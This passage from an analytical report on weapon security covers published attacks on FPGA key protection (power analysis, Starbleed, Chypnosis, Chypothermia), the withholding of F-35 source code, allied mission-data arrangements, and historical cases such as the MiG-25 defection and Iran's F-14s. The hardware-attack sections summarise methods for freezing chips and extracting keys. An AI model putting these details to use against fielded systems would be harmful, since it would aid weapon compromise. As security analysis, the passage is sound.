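A cover must react to a thin drill but not to an ordinary change in the weather, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a dilemma. False alarms add up over a weapon's life. Suppose an army stores 5,000 missiles for 20 years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of erasing its own key by mistake. About 2 per cent, or roughly 100 missiles, would be useless by the end (1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02). A designer who finds this unacceptable has to make the sensor less sensitive, which makes tampering harder to detect.

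Keys made this way are also vulnerable while the unit is running, because the key then has to exist somewhere inside the chip. An attacker who can freeze the chip at that moment may be able to read it. Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) also point out in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that an attacker who can load their own circuit onto an FPGA could use it to read the PUF's output, so the chip must refuse any file it has not verified.

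### Getting past the encryption

Xilinx claimed that the encryption on its Virtex-II Pro chips could resist most attacks, even by well-funded intelligence agencies. In *Read The Free Bitstream* (2011), Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues broke it by measuring the chip's power consumption, using basic laboratory equipment and no inside knowledge of the decryption circuit.

A chip draws slightly more current when more of its bits change, so the current it draws during decryption depends on the key. The attacker records this current, guesses a small piece of the key, predicts the resulting current and checks the prediction against the recording. The chip's longest key had 168 bits, which gives about 4 × 10⁵⁰ possibilities, far too many to try. But a 6-bit piece has only 64 possibilities, so an attacker who can check each piece separately needs about 28 × 64 = 1,792 guesses for the whole key.

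Recording one power-up gave the researchers more than enough data, and a desktop computer found the key in three minutes. The battery did not protect the key, because it stayed connected throughout. In a second paper, *On the Portability of Side-Channel Attacks* (2011), Moradi, Kasper and Paar reported that they had also completely broken the encryption of three later Xilinx families "with moderate effort". Xilinx and other makers then improved their defences against such measurements.

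Ender and colleagues found that Xilinx's 7-Series chips acted on part of a configuration file before checking that the file was genuine. Their attack, Starbleed, used a doctored file to make a chip decrypt its own secrets and place them, 32 bits at a time, where the attacker could read them. The attacker needed no measurements and no copy of the key, only access to the port that engineers use to configure the chip. On some products, an attacker might reach that port over a network.

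Starbleed also let the researchers forge configuration files that a chip accepted as genuine. An attacker could therefore change what a device did, for example by removing a limit the seller had set. The locks on disabled features are often in the same file, so an attacker could remove those too.

The researchers told Xilinx about the flaw on 24 September 2019. The company confirmed it the next day and said that no patch was possible without changing the silicon. Christof Paar, one of the three researchers, also said that only replacing the chip would close the gap, according to CASA, a security research cluster at Ruhr University Bochum. The 7-Series accounted for about 35 per cent of Xilinx's revenue at the time. Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips resisted the attack.

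Ender and colleagues found the flaw by studying Xilinx's public documents and experimenting with the chips. An intelligence service could have found it the same way years earlier and kept it secret. A protection may therefore have failed years before an attack on it is published.

### Stopping the erasure

Neither power measurement nor Starbleed made a chip erase its key. The Virtex-II Pro had no defence against power measurement, and a 7-Series chip that received a doctored file rejected it and reset but kept the key, so the attacker could try again. Since 2025 researchers have also defeated chips with sensors designed to detect attacks. Most erasure circuits need a clock pulse to work, so they can't erase the key if the clock stops.

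In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) stopped a chip's clock by lowering the supply voltage very quickly. Within a narrow voltage range, the chip's circuits can no longer switch but its memory cells still hold their contents. A drop from an ordinary laboratory power supply set off the voltage alarm, but a faster drop froze the chip before the alarm could respond. AMD acknowledges in *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* that its on-chip monitor is too slow, and that the attacker then has unlimited time to extract the data.

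The researchers read the frozen chip in two ways. One used a type of laser microscope that chip makers use to find faults, and took about 35 minutes to read a single bit. The other measured how the chip's power wiring reflected radio-frequency signals. After practising on an unprotected chip, they recovered one byte of a key, even though the design split the key into three random-looking parts to prevent this.

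At 35 minutes per bit, a 256-bit key would take the microscope about 149 hours. *Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratories rent out such tools for a few hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, the microscope time would cost about $45,000, or three times that if the key were split into three parts. This leaves out skilled staff and the work of finding the key on the chip, which could cost far more, but even a small state could afford the sum.

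Ruhr University Bochum (2025) reports that the attack also bypassed the alarm system of OpenTitan, an open design for security chips, and that the researchers had warned the chipmakers AMD and Microchip. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) lists its PolarFire SoC chip family as affected. The researchers proposed fixing the flaw with an erasure circuit that does not wait for the clock.

Dana and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, defeated the repair by cooling the chip. In liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, the clock and the sensors failed while the memory kept its data. Because cooling is slow and a temperature alarm could detect it, they also tried cooling the chip moderately, to a temperature that an alarm would have to allow. This slowed the detector enough that it could not respond in time to a fast voltage drop.

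Weapons are particularly vulnerable to this attack because they have to work in the cold. Equipment for the Arctic must tolerate −40 °C, so its temperature alarm has to be set well below that. Dana and colleagues give military drones as an example of systems that often have no temperature alarm, because an alarm that erased the key at high altitude would end the mission. They built a countermeasure that warms the sensor with its own small heater, which uses extra power and space on the chip.

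| Attack | Main equipment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement (Moradi and colleagues, 2011) | Oscilloscope and desktop computer | Under an hour | All the keys, and so the whole file |
| Starbleed (Ender and colleagues, 2020) | Access to the configuration port | 3 h 42 min for one model, about 10 h for the largest | The whole file, and the power to forge one |
| Chypnosis (Mitard and colleagues, 2025) | Fast power source, with a laser microscope or radio-frequency instrument | About 35 min per memory cell with the microscope | A frozen chip, and one byte of a protected key |
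| Chypothermia (Dana and colleagues, 2026) | Liquid nitrogen, or a cooling chamber and a fast power source | Depends on how the attacker then reads the chip | A frozen chip that has not erased its secrets |

Sensors may also weaken without any attack. Cetin and colleagues aged an FPGA for 535 hours by running it hot and at 20 per cent above normal voltage. The output of one common type of sensor fell by 44 per cent, with over three-quarters of the drop in the first 100 hours. The chip's built-in temperature sensor stopped giving valid readings after 36 hours and returned the code for absolute zero. The researchers saw no alarm, though a low reading would not necessarily trigger an alarm meant for overheating.

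These tests show that sensors drift, but the researchers did not attack the aged chip, so the tests do not show that an old chip is easier to break. The stress was also harsher than years in storage. Still, a designer cannot assume that an alarm threshold set on a new chip will be right when the weapon is twenty years old. Recalibrating the threshold later could let an attacker gradually shift the accepted range, so Cetin and colleagues recommend strict limits on how far it can move.

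AMD responded to another laser attack on the 7-Series with a bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2 September 2026). In it, AMD tells customers to treat physical possession of the chip as outside its guarantee of confidentiality. For devices at higher risk, it recommends coatings and enclosures that sense or reveal tampering. Whoever captures a weapon has physical possession of its chips, so the weapon's designer cannot rely on the chip alone.

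### Why a fielded weapon is hard to protect

A captured missile has only the protections its designer built in, possibly decades earlier. If it detects tampering, nobody will respond, whereas a bank can keep its encryption equipment in a guarded building where an alarm brings people. The attacker also chooses the temperature, the voltage and the time.

The attacker can also work slowly. American forces had lost an estimated 30 of one weapon mentioned in GAO's audit, and a laboratory with that many samples could destroy most of them and still have some left to work on. Having more than one sample also speeds up some attacks. Ender and colleagues note that two chips holding the same file can share the work of Starbleed. If the designer chose a commercial chip, the attacker can buy more to practice on instead of using up captured weapons.

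Giving every missile in a production run the same key makes this worse, because an attacker who opens one missile can read the files of all the others, including later software updates that use the same key. Ender and colleagues call a shared key tempting because it greatly simplifies key management. With a separate key for each missile, the owner has to keep thousands of keys safe and encrypt each update thousands of times.

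The flaw behind Starbleed is also hard to repair because it is part of the chip, whereas a software company can send out a correction within days. FPGAs stay in use for decades, and replacing one in a weapon can mean redesigning and retesting the circuit board around it. The owner can replace the chips only in weapons it still has. A rival that captured a missile in 2015 and failed to get past its protection could have kept it and tried again after the Starbleed paper appeared in 2020, provided the key had survived.

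An attacker who breaks the encryption gets a file that describes circuits and must still work out what they do, although free software for translating some Xilinx files already existed in 2011. Making a copy also requires materials and factories, but the part of the design that distinguishes targets from decoys may be enough to develop a countermeasure.

Anti-tamper protection therefore adds time to *c* in the copier's lag mainly while a rival is searching for a way in. That search may take years, but the Starbleed attack itself runs in hours. Once a rival has a method, it can use it on every weapon that relies on the same chip in the same way, so the chip protects the second weapon much less than the first.

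## Withheld source code and the F-35

A missile cannot work without its compiled program, so a rival who captures one can try to extract the program from the chip. The missile does work without its source code, so the seller can keep that at home, where nobody can get it by buying, capturing or dismantling the weapon. Withholding the source code also gives the seller leverage over the buyer, even an ally. Both effects are visible in the F-35, whose source code the United States has refused to every foreign country, including the eight that helped pay to develop the aircraft.

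### What a buyer can change

Programmers name the things in their source code and add comments, so a colleague can see that a certain number is, for example, the signal strength at which the aircraft warns its pilot. A program called a compiler translates the text into instructions for the processor and discards most of the names and comments, so the compiled version is slow to read. The Aviationist's *F-35 JSF not an open source platform* (2009) puts the F-35's code at 8 million lines. At an invented rate of 100 lines a day, one analyst would need about 360 years to work out the whole program, and a team of 100 would need under four. A rival interested only in how the jet handles one kind of radar signal could skip most of the code.

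According to Joel Johnson, an analyst quoted in Teal Group's *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code*, the code controls everything from weapons integration to the radar and how the aircraft flies. A country that had the code and could load a changed version might therefore add its own missile. Other countries have to persuade the manufacturer to add it for them. Britain got a missile and a guided bomb of its choice approved for the F-35 by insisting on them during the aircraft's development.

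The mission data file is separate from this code. It is a library, loaded before a flight, that describes the radars, aircraft and other transmitters the jet may meet, so that the jet can identify them and the pilot can avoid or jam them. It needs updating more often than the code because it depends on which enemy the jet will face and which transmitters that enemy has recently started using. Tim Welde, who commanded the American squadron that makes these files, called an F-35 without one "a very pretty, and some would say very loud, aircraft" (Tortorano, 2015, *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs*).

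| What the buyer has | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled software only | Use the functions the seller built | Add a function or correct a fault |
| Also the means to edit and test mission data | Add a new radar to the library and use its own intelligence to describe it | Change how the sensors process a signal |
| Also the source code, with the tools and keys to build and load it | Change any function, including which weapons the jet can fire | Make the jet's spare parts |

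### A new radar appears

Suppose Italian F-35s are patrolling near a country that has just switched on a new air defence radar. The jets pick up its signal, but the mission data file has no matching entry, so the pilots see an unidentified transmitter or, worse, the name of a similar but less dangerous one. Each jet stores its data encrypted on a removable memory device, which the ground crew decrypts after landing. Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, told a British parliamentary committee in 2017 that decryption took about 12 seconds per minute of data, so a two-hour flight would need 24 minutes.

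The squadron then asks for a change. The US Department of the Air Force's manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) covers electronic warfare equipment in general, and Italy's procedure is probably similar. Under the manual, the officer making the request marks it routine, urgent or an emergency. Engineers put everything else aside and work around the clock on an emergency. An urgent change should reach the field within 72 hours, and a routine one normally goes into a scheduled update.

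Italy's engineers for this work are at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, so the request has to be sent to the United States. Intelligence analysts check whether the signal is a new radar or an error in the recording, and the engineers begin without waiting for the answer. They work out how the radar affects the aircraft and choose a response, which could be to do nothing, advise pilots to fly differently, or change the mission data, the main software or the hardware.

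How much Italy can do for itself depends on whether the jet needs new data or new software. If the jet's sensors can already pick out the radar and only its description is missing, Italian engineers can write the new entry. If the radar changes its signal in a way that the software cannot follow, the software has to be rewritten, which takes the source code. Italy can then only ask for the change and wait for the Americans to release a new version to all users. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, such versions were supposed to come out every year but were taking 18 months. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that rivals are making their systems more complex and adaptable, so Italy may have to wait like this more often.

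If a new entry is enough, the Italians test the draft mission data file in a laboratory that has the aircraft's real electronic warfare equipment. Simulators imitate enemy radars while the team watches a copy of the cockpit screen, as Aronson describes in *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*. The finished file goes back to Italy, where crews load it onto the jets. After the next flights, the pilots review their recordings and tell the engineers how well the file worked.

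A complete new file takes much longer than a single entry, normally three months according to NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024). When an American carrier left for the Middle East earlier than planned in 2024, a team made a file for its F-35 squadron in six weeks, with more than 100 updates and improvements. It still arrived two weeks after the squadron did. So American squadrons, which are not subject to an ally's rules, also fly for a time with an older library than they would like.

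The commander of the wing that does this work said that updates used to come perhaps once or twice a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. He was looking for software to pick out unfamiliar signals automatically but had not found any he trusted. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* (Aronson, 2023) describes trials of a faster wartime process in which engineers shorten the review and tell commanders how much risk remains.

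### Britain's demand for the code

Britain had a stronger claim to the source code than any other ally. It put $2 billion into the aircraft's development in 2001 and was the only top-level partner. Lockheed Martin says this bought Britain a 25 per cent stake in the design specification, as much influence as each of the three American services. British companies also supply 15 per cent of every F-35 by value.

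By the end of 2005, a dispute over American restrictions on sharing technology had raised fears that Britain would leave the programme, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*. Lord Drayson, the British minister responsible for buying weapons, took a warning to the US Senate in 2006. Britain threatened to scrap plans for up to 138 jets if it could not maintain and upgrade them without American involvement, according to Wolf's Reuters article *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes* (2009).

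President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair settled the matter that year with a statement on Britain's "operational sovereignty", which broadly means the freedom to use and support its own jets as it chooses. The two governments reached a technology transfer agreement in August. But the promise of operational sovereignty left open how Britain would get that freedom. British officials could hope that it included the source code, while the Pentagon could argue that Britain would be sovereign enough if it always received the updates it needed.

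On 24 November 2009 Reuters published an interview with Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs at the Pentagon. He said that no partner would get the source code, adding, "That includes everybody." An American facility would make the changes and send new software to all users.

The British defence ministry at first said nothing, according to Aviation Week's *U.K. Stung By Pentagon Move To Withhold F-35 Codes*. Two weeks later the ministry gave a statement, which Reuters reported under the headline *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. The headline went further than the statement, which said the ministry was confident of receiving the "data needed" for operational sovereignty, on the basis of the 2006 agreements, but did not mention the source code. The ministry seems to have been preparing to accept less than the code without admitting that it had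 lost the argument.

Britain gave way because by 2009 it risked losing far more than the aircraft. A treaty to ease American export controls for British companies was waiting in the US Senate, and a congressional source quoted in *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) warned that abandoning the F-35 over the code would look like putting the special relationship in jeopardy. Britain had also asked for its own reprogramming laboratory. Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted by TWZ, says the Americans definitively refused this in 2009 because they judged that the partners were already committed and would trust the United States to act in good faith.

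Britain would probably have had more leverage in 2001, before it paid its $2 billion and its companies began to depend on the orders. The military news site StrategyPage, in *Information Warfare* (2009), reported that Israel had also threatened to withdraw over the code. It correctly predicted that both countries would buy the jet anyway.

Some British researchers thought the refusal would later hurt the United States. In *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, Moore, Young and colleagues (2010) accept that Washington had every reason to protect its best technology, but argue that its rules discourage allies from joining American-led projects. Other countries, they argue, will ask what to expect if the United States treats its closest ally this way.

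### Laboratories in Florida

Instead of the code, the partners got a share in making mission data. In 2016 the US Air Force set up the F-35 Partner Support Complex at Eglin. Farr's *Eglin activates F-35 Partner Support Complex* quotes its director as saying that the partners could not make mission data themselves at that point. American staff supplied Norway's first file, which Risma's *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway* dates to within days of the arrival of the country's first jets.

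Two laboratories for allies followed. The one for Norway and Italy dates to June 2019, according to Aviation Today's *BAE Systems Receive USAF Contract Support Mission Data Loads F-35* (2023). The one for Australia, Canada and Britain moved to Eglin from Lockheed Martin's factory in Texas in February 2020. The British and Australian air forces made it No. 80 Squadron in April 2024, and Canada was to join that July, according to DVIDS's *RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron F-35 reprogramming mission* (2024).

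350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC*, the American unit's official page, gives the staffing:

| Laboratory | Allied military staff | American staff |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada and Britain | 60 (40 British, 20 Australian) | 30 |
| Norway and Italy | 15 (8 Italian, 7 Norwegian) | 35 |
| All other foreign users | None listed | 40 |

Americans therefore make up 105 of the 180 people, or 58 per cent, but the foreign users pay for everything. US security rules reserve some tasks for US citizens, and policy forbids foreign users from running independent tests outside the continental United States. Aviation Week's *U.S. Will Keep Locks On JSF Software Updates* describes foreign air forces as compelled to fund the $150 million laboratories.

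The arrangement gives the allies real influence over what goes into a file. Lockheed Martin told the British Parliament that Britain could program and check its files using its own intelligence, and Italy completed its first file ahead of schedule. But the Italian team's leader said the work would have taken much longer without American training and support. An ally that wanted to do the work at home would need permission and its own simulators and test equipment.

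The F-35's logistics network, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), also runs through the United States, where a system connects to each country's central server. ALIS tracks maintenance and spare parts, and crews also use it to load mission data and retrieve what the jet collected. An Italian wing commander told The Aviationist in 2019 that if one of his jets needed a part from a warehouse abroad, he had to reveal that need, but he did not want to reveal everything else the network held about his jets. The programme was then testing changes that would let each country choose what to share.

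ALIS worked so badly that the Pentagon has been replacing it with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The replacement was probably unfinished in early 2026. Trevithick's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (2026) says the transition was still under way, but The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) describes ODIN as having already taken over.

### Israel's wider rights

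Israel is the only country known to have negotiated exemptions from much of this. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reports that Israel is the only foreign operator allowed to run its jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install software written by its own companies, and carry out major overhauls without American help. It still needs spare parts from abroad, though it appears to have extra sources for them. It also still gets American help with mission data, as the Eglin unit's page lists it among the countries that pay for that work.

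There is no public evidence that Israel received the source code, and Schreiber's "everybody" presumably included Israel. Developers can write software that works alongside a program through agreed connections without seeing the program's source code. If Israel does this, the United States has kept the code secret and still given Israel much of the freedom that Britain wanted. Britain had paid for development and planned to buy more jets than Israel, so money does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is the law that guarantees Israel's military edge, since no such law covers Britain.

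### Keeping secrets and controlling allies

A seller that trusts all its buyers may still refuse to share its source code, because each country that holds the code is another place a spy could steal it from. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Fast Facts* (2026) counts 20 countries in the programme. Suppose each country with the code had a 1 in 100 chance of having it stolen in any year. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent if only the United States had the code (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 98 per cent if all 20 countries had it (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). The 1 per cent is invented, and the United States is probably the most attractive target of the 20, but even a careful ally adds some risk.

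Withholding the source code lengthens *a* in the copier's lag only for the software, so a crashed jet is still valuable to a rival. The United States and Britain went to great trouble to recover a British F-35 that crashed in the Mediterranean in 2021 and an American one lost in the South China Sea in early 2022. According to The Aviationist, they wanted to protect the airframe, not the source code. A rival with a wreck could study its shape, coatings, sensors and engine. If it could also decrypt the mission data file, it would learn which of its own radars the F-35 recognises and could change them.

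Secrecy explains the laboratory rules less fully. Allies already have the F-35's sensors. The laboratories add simulators, tools and American expertise, and a rival who got into one could learn how well the jet copes with each threat, so Washington has some reason to want them guarded. But the same rules mean that no ally except perhaps Israel could produce a properly tested mission data file if the Americans shut it out of Eglin. This gives Washington control over its allies, whether or not that was the purpose.

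The refusal also suits Lockheed Martin, which would lose business if customers could change the software themselves. Even the Pentagon has struggled to get software rights from the company. Host (2019) reported in Janes that a dispute over the rights to nine algorithms had delayed a simulator that the F-35 programme needed before full-rate production. Two years earlier, Lockheed Martin had told the British Parliament that the US government received unlimited rights to technical data that it had paid for and that the contract required. The two accounts are consistent if the company claimed to have developed the nine algorithms with its own money.

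### The "kill switch"

In March 2025, newspapers in several European countries asked whether the United States could remotely disable those countries' F-35s. The rumour was old, but the Trump administration had just cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European governments wondered whether they might be next.

Officials denied within days that the F-35 has a kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said on 5 March that there was no indication of one, and the Swiss defence department said on 7 March that nobody could block the jet by interfering with its electronics from outside. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch", a statement that Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* reproduces. TWZ found no evidence of one either. Nobody outside the programme can inspect the jet's 8 million lines of secret code, so believing the denials requires some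 trust. But a hidden switch would greatly endanger the United States, because an enemy who discovered it could use it against American jets.

TWZ argues that the question hardly matters, since Washington could get the same result by withdrawing its support. Export rules bar countries from opening many of the jet's sealed electronic units, so they send them to approved facilities for repair. Even American squadrons are short of spare parts. According to Breaking Defense, the head of the Pentagon's testing office once said the jet could operate for up to 30 days without connecting to ALIS, and wanted the services to test longer periods. Apart from that 30-day figure, the speeds in the table below are rough guesses.

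| What Washington withholds | Effect on the buyer's jets | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts and repairs | Fewer jets can fly | Weeks or months, depending on stocks |
| The logistics network | Maintenance and mission planning become much harder | Begins after about 30 days |
| Mission data | The jets fly but recognise fewer threats | Worsens each time an enemy changes its radars |
| New software | No new weapons or functions, and no corrections | Years |

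TWZ expects an F-35 fleet without support to become unusable quickly, while The Aviationist describes a gradual loss of capability. They differ partly because TWZ gives more weight to spare parts, and The Aviationist to software and data. Nobody can check either forecast, because the United States has never cut off support to a country already flying the jet at home.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, with the support of other partners, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air defence missiles. It refused to deliver jets that Turkey had already paid for, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain. The United States did this without changing the aircraft's software.

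Withdrawing support from an ally would also hurt the seller by breaking contracts, alarming other customers and possibly interrupting the supply of parts from the ally's factories. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, pointed out in March 2025 that Britain's largest defence company earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States and 26 per cent in Britain, so the dependence is mutual. A threat to withdraw support can work even if the seller never carries it out, because an ally that knows its jets would stop flying may avoid a quarrel.

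Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, thinks the worry about F-35 data is misplaced for another reason. He argues that a country that depends on the United States for targeting, satellite communications, surveillance and munitions would have bigger problems than its mission data if the Americans left. The Swiss government made the more general point that only a country that developed its weapons entirely at home could be fully independent, and that this was not economically realistic for Switzerland. Both arguments suggest that the source code would have given Britain or Switzerland much less independence than the quarrel implied.

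### The jailbreak remark

In a radio podcast in mid-February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, was asked about the F-35's dependence on the United States. He said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone means removing the manufacturer's restrictions so that the phone accepts unapproved software. The F-35 is the only fighter the Netherlands flies, according to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026).

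Tuinman gave no details, and he may have meant what a country might attempt in an emergency, not anything the Netherlands had tried. He also said the F-35 would still be better than other fighters without updates. By the end of the month a new government had taken office and Derk Boswijk had replaced him, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *A look at the defence news 23 February 1 March* (2026).

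David Cenciotti, the editor of The Aviationist, replied that a phone is a poor comparison because phone makers expect owners to install software, while the F-35's designers did not. He expects the jet to reject any program without valid cryptographic proof of its origin. A country that managed to read the software would still lack the keys, the development tools and a way to test changes before risking a pilot's life. He bases this on how engineers normally protect such systems, since the F-35's own protections are secret.

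He argues persuasively that modifying the jet would be difficult, but he does not show that it is impossible. The Starbleed attack used forged files that a widely used commercial chip accepted as genuine, which the chip's maker had not expected. A government that owns dozens of F-35s has years of access to the hardware, but it would need a great deal of money and skill, and it alone would be responsible if a modified jet crashed.

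Trevithick's objection applies even if a country managed to change the software. It would still need spare parts, and the attempt could lead to legal action by Lockheed Martin and a cut-off in supplies. A country would only try it if relations with Washington had already collapsed, and by then the parts might have stopped coming anyway. Withholding the code is therefore only one of several restraints on an ally, and probably not the first that would ground its jets.

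### What the refusal achieved and cost

No theft of the F-35's source code has become public. This is weak evidence that withholding the code worked, because a government that stole it would not announce the theft, and the victim might not know. Spies did obtain F-35 design data from companies' computers, which shows that rivals were trying to steal the aircraft's secrets. Keeping the code in one country did not guard against theft inside that country.

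The buyers have paid most of the direct cost, covering the laboratories, the salaries of the American staff and the personnel they send to Florida. The policy's effect on delays is harder to separate from other problems. In 2017 the American laboratory needed 12 to 15 months to produce a fully verified set of mission data for the jet's main operational tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, blamed the laboratory's cumbersome tools and outdated or incomplete hardware. A later DOT&E review found that the laboratory still lacked adequate equipment and that the F-35 office had cut the laboratory's funding. These problems affected American squadrons as well as allies who relied on American staff and tools.

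The F-35's worst software delay began in June 2023, when, Janes reports, the Pentagon suspended deliveries of new jets because a new set of computers and software was unstable. Deliveries resumed in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software, and later that year the jets were still arriving with software that was not ready for combat. Having the source code would probably not have helped any customer, since Lockheed Martin had it and could not solve the problem quickly. But when one company makes all the changes, every air force has to wait for it at the same time.

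No country is known to have cancelled an F-35 order because it could not have the source code. Lockheed Martin's July 2026 list gave Britain's planned purchase as 138 jets, the same number Britain had threatened before 2009 to scrap. The list still included 88 jets for Canada, which was reviewing its order, so it shows planned purchases but not how firm they are.

The F-35's software made doubts about Washington's reliability worse in 2025 and 2026. Buyers who could maintain it themselves would have had less reason to care who was president. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the Pentagon denied the existence of a kill switch after two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans. Fortune's *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) includes a warning that delayed updates could leave a whole fleet inoperable if relations soured.

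Buyers who want that freedom have to start work long before they need it. The joint fighter being developed by Britain, Italy and Japan is still years away. Turkey flew its own design, the Kaan, in 2024, after losing access to the F-35. Bronk estimated in 2025 that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

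## Losses that went round the protections

Rivals have often learned a weapon's secrets without buying an export variant, defeating an anti-tamper device or stealing source code. The best-documented cases involve a pilot who defected, a revolution that turned a customer into an enemy, a former Soviet republic that sold weapons it had inherited, a drone that came down in hostile territory, and hackers who copied a manufacturer's files. How much a rival gained depended heavily on its ability to use the material. Iran was involved in three of these cases and gained less than it claimed.

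### A defector's MiG-25

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet air defence pilot, flew his MiG-25 interceptor across the Sea of Japan, landed at Hakodate and asked for asylum in the United States. He evaded two Japanese fighters on the way, and Japanese radar lost him for 26 minutes because he was flying low, according to Facts on File's *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976).

The aircraft came from a Soviet unit, so weakening the export variant could not have protected it. The CIA recounts that Japan, concerned about its relations with Moscow, limited the loss by restricting American access and sending the aircraft home in 30 crates. According to a declassified 1976 file at the Ford Presidential Library, some requirements would go unmet because they involved detailed testing and laboratory work, which nobody was planning.

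Even this restricted inspection showed the Americans within 60 days that the MiG-25 had a short range and that its radar could not track targets flying close to the ground, according to The National Interest's *A Russian Pilot Defected with a MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet*. Attacking aircraft were already supposed to fly in below radar coverage, so nobody needed to invent a countermeasure. American planners had feared a much better aircraft, and Moscow's main loss was that they no longer overestimated it. Moscow billed Japan $10 million for damage to the aircraft, and Japan billed Moscow $40,000 for the airfield and the shipping.

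Belenko stayed in the West, and the CIA organised months of debriefings. Anti-tamper devices can hide how a radar works, but a pilot who defects can describe what it cannot do.

An owner can regain some of its advantage by changing the equipment that a rival has seen. Make Tech Easier, a consumer technology site, says that Soviet engineers began a rushed redesign of the MiG-25's radar and electronics within months of the loss. The site is a weak source for Soviet decisions, and a better radar may already have been in development. The American response to a similar loss three years later is better documented.

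### Iran's F-14s

That loss can be traced partly to the MiG-25. In the 1970s Soviet MiG-25s were flying into Iranian airspace, and the shah wanted a fighter that could stop them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*. He chose the F-14 Tomcat, a new US Navy fighter whose radar and Phoenix missile let a crew hit an aircraft 100 miles away. Iran ordered 80 F-14s with missiles for $2 billion and received 79 of the planes. Congress had stopped funding the F-14, so the sale may have saved it.

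After the 1979 revolution, American security experts "assumed that every weapon in Iran was compromised" and open to Soviet inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Assumes Soviets Saw Diverted Missile Hardware*. Iran had 284 Phoenix missiles by then. The United States therefore modified the Navy's own Phoenixes in 1979 and 1980 to foil any defence Moscow might develop. The experts were assuming the worst and did not claim to know that Soviet engineers had examined a missile, but the Navy's missiles had to be modified either way.

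An Iranian officer told Smithsonian magazine that American technicians from Hughes, which made the Phoenix missile, sabotaged 16 of the missiles before leaving Iran. He said Iran later repaired all 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy.

The end of American support limited Iran more than the sabotage did. When border clashes with Iraq began in September 1980, most of the 77 surviving F-14s could not fly or had radars that did not work. Iran got about a dozen back on patrol within days and then tried to keep 60 in service. Smithsonian magazine puts the number in service at 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986. Farzin Nadimi, an Iran specialist quoted in Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), says Iran kept 20 to 30 operational during the war.

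Sources disagree about what caused the decline. Smithsonian magazine blames intensive flying and a shortage of qualified mechanics, and rejects the common belief that Iran lacked parts. A CIA assessment held that restrictions on American-made parts were a key handicap for Iran's air force. Both shortages followed from the break with Washington. Many technicians had left with the Americans, and the new regime had jailed or murdered some of the others. Combat losses also contributed. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* cites an estimate that, of about 450 American-made fighters of all types, Iran had lost 175 and grounded another 175 by April 1982, leaving about 100.

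CIA's *Iran* estimated that Iran's air force was flying at 10 to 20 per cent of its pre-revolution level, partly because commanders wanted to conserve their remaining American parts. Weapons in storage could also become useless. Smithsonian magazine reports that Iran stopped using the Phoenix missile in 1986 because it lacked thermal batteries, the single-use units that power the missile in flight.

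But the cut-off never grounded the whole fleet. Iran stripped some F-14s to repair others and bought smuggled parts through brokers and front companies, according to Michigan Public. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them torn apart by machine to keep parts from reaching Iran. Tom Cooper, an Austrian aviation analyst, believes only about ten Iranian F-14s were operational when the 2026 conflict began.

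Iran's experience with its F-14s is the closest precedent for the United States cutting off support for a country's F-35s. The F-35s would probably fare worse, because Iran had bought ten years of spare parts with its aircraft, and the F-14 did not depend on mission data files from Florida or a logistics network with its hub in the United States.

Iran did not copy the F-14, although it had 79 of them, four decades and strong reasons to build its own. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (2019) found Iran adept at keeping its old American aircraft flying but judged them significantly inferior to those of its regional rivals. According to FlightGlobal, the agency also concluded in that report that Iran could not produce a complete combat aircraft. Soviet engineers had put a copy of the Sidewinder missile into limited service in about two years, but a fighter is far more complex, and they had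 a much larger industry behind them. Iran had more success altering weapons than copying them. Its engineers adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, so that aircraft could fire it at other aircraft.

### Moldova's MiG-29s

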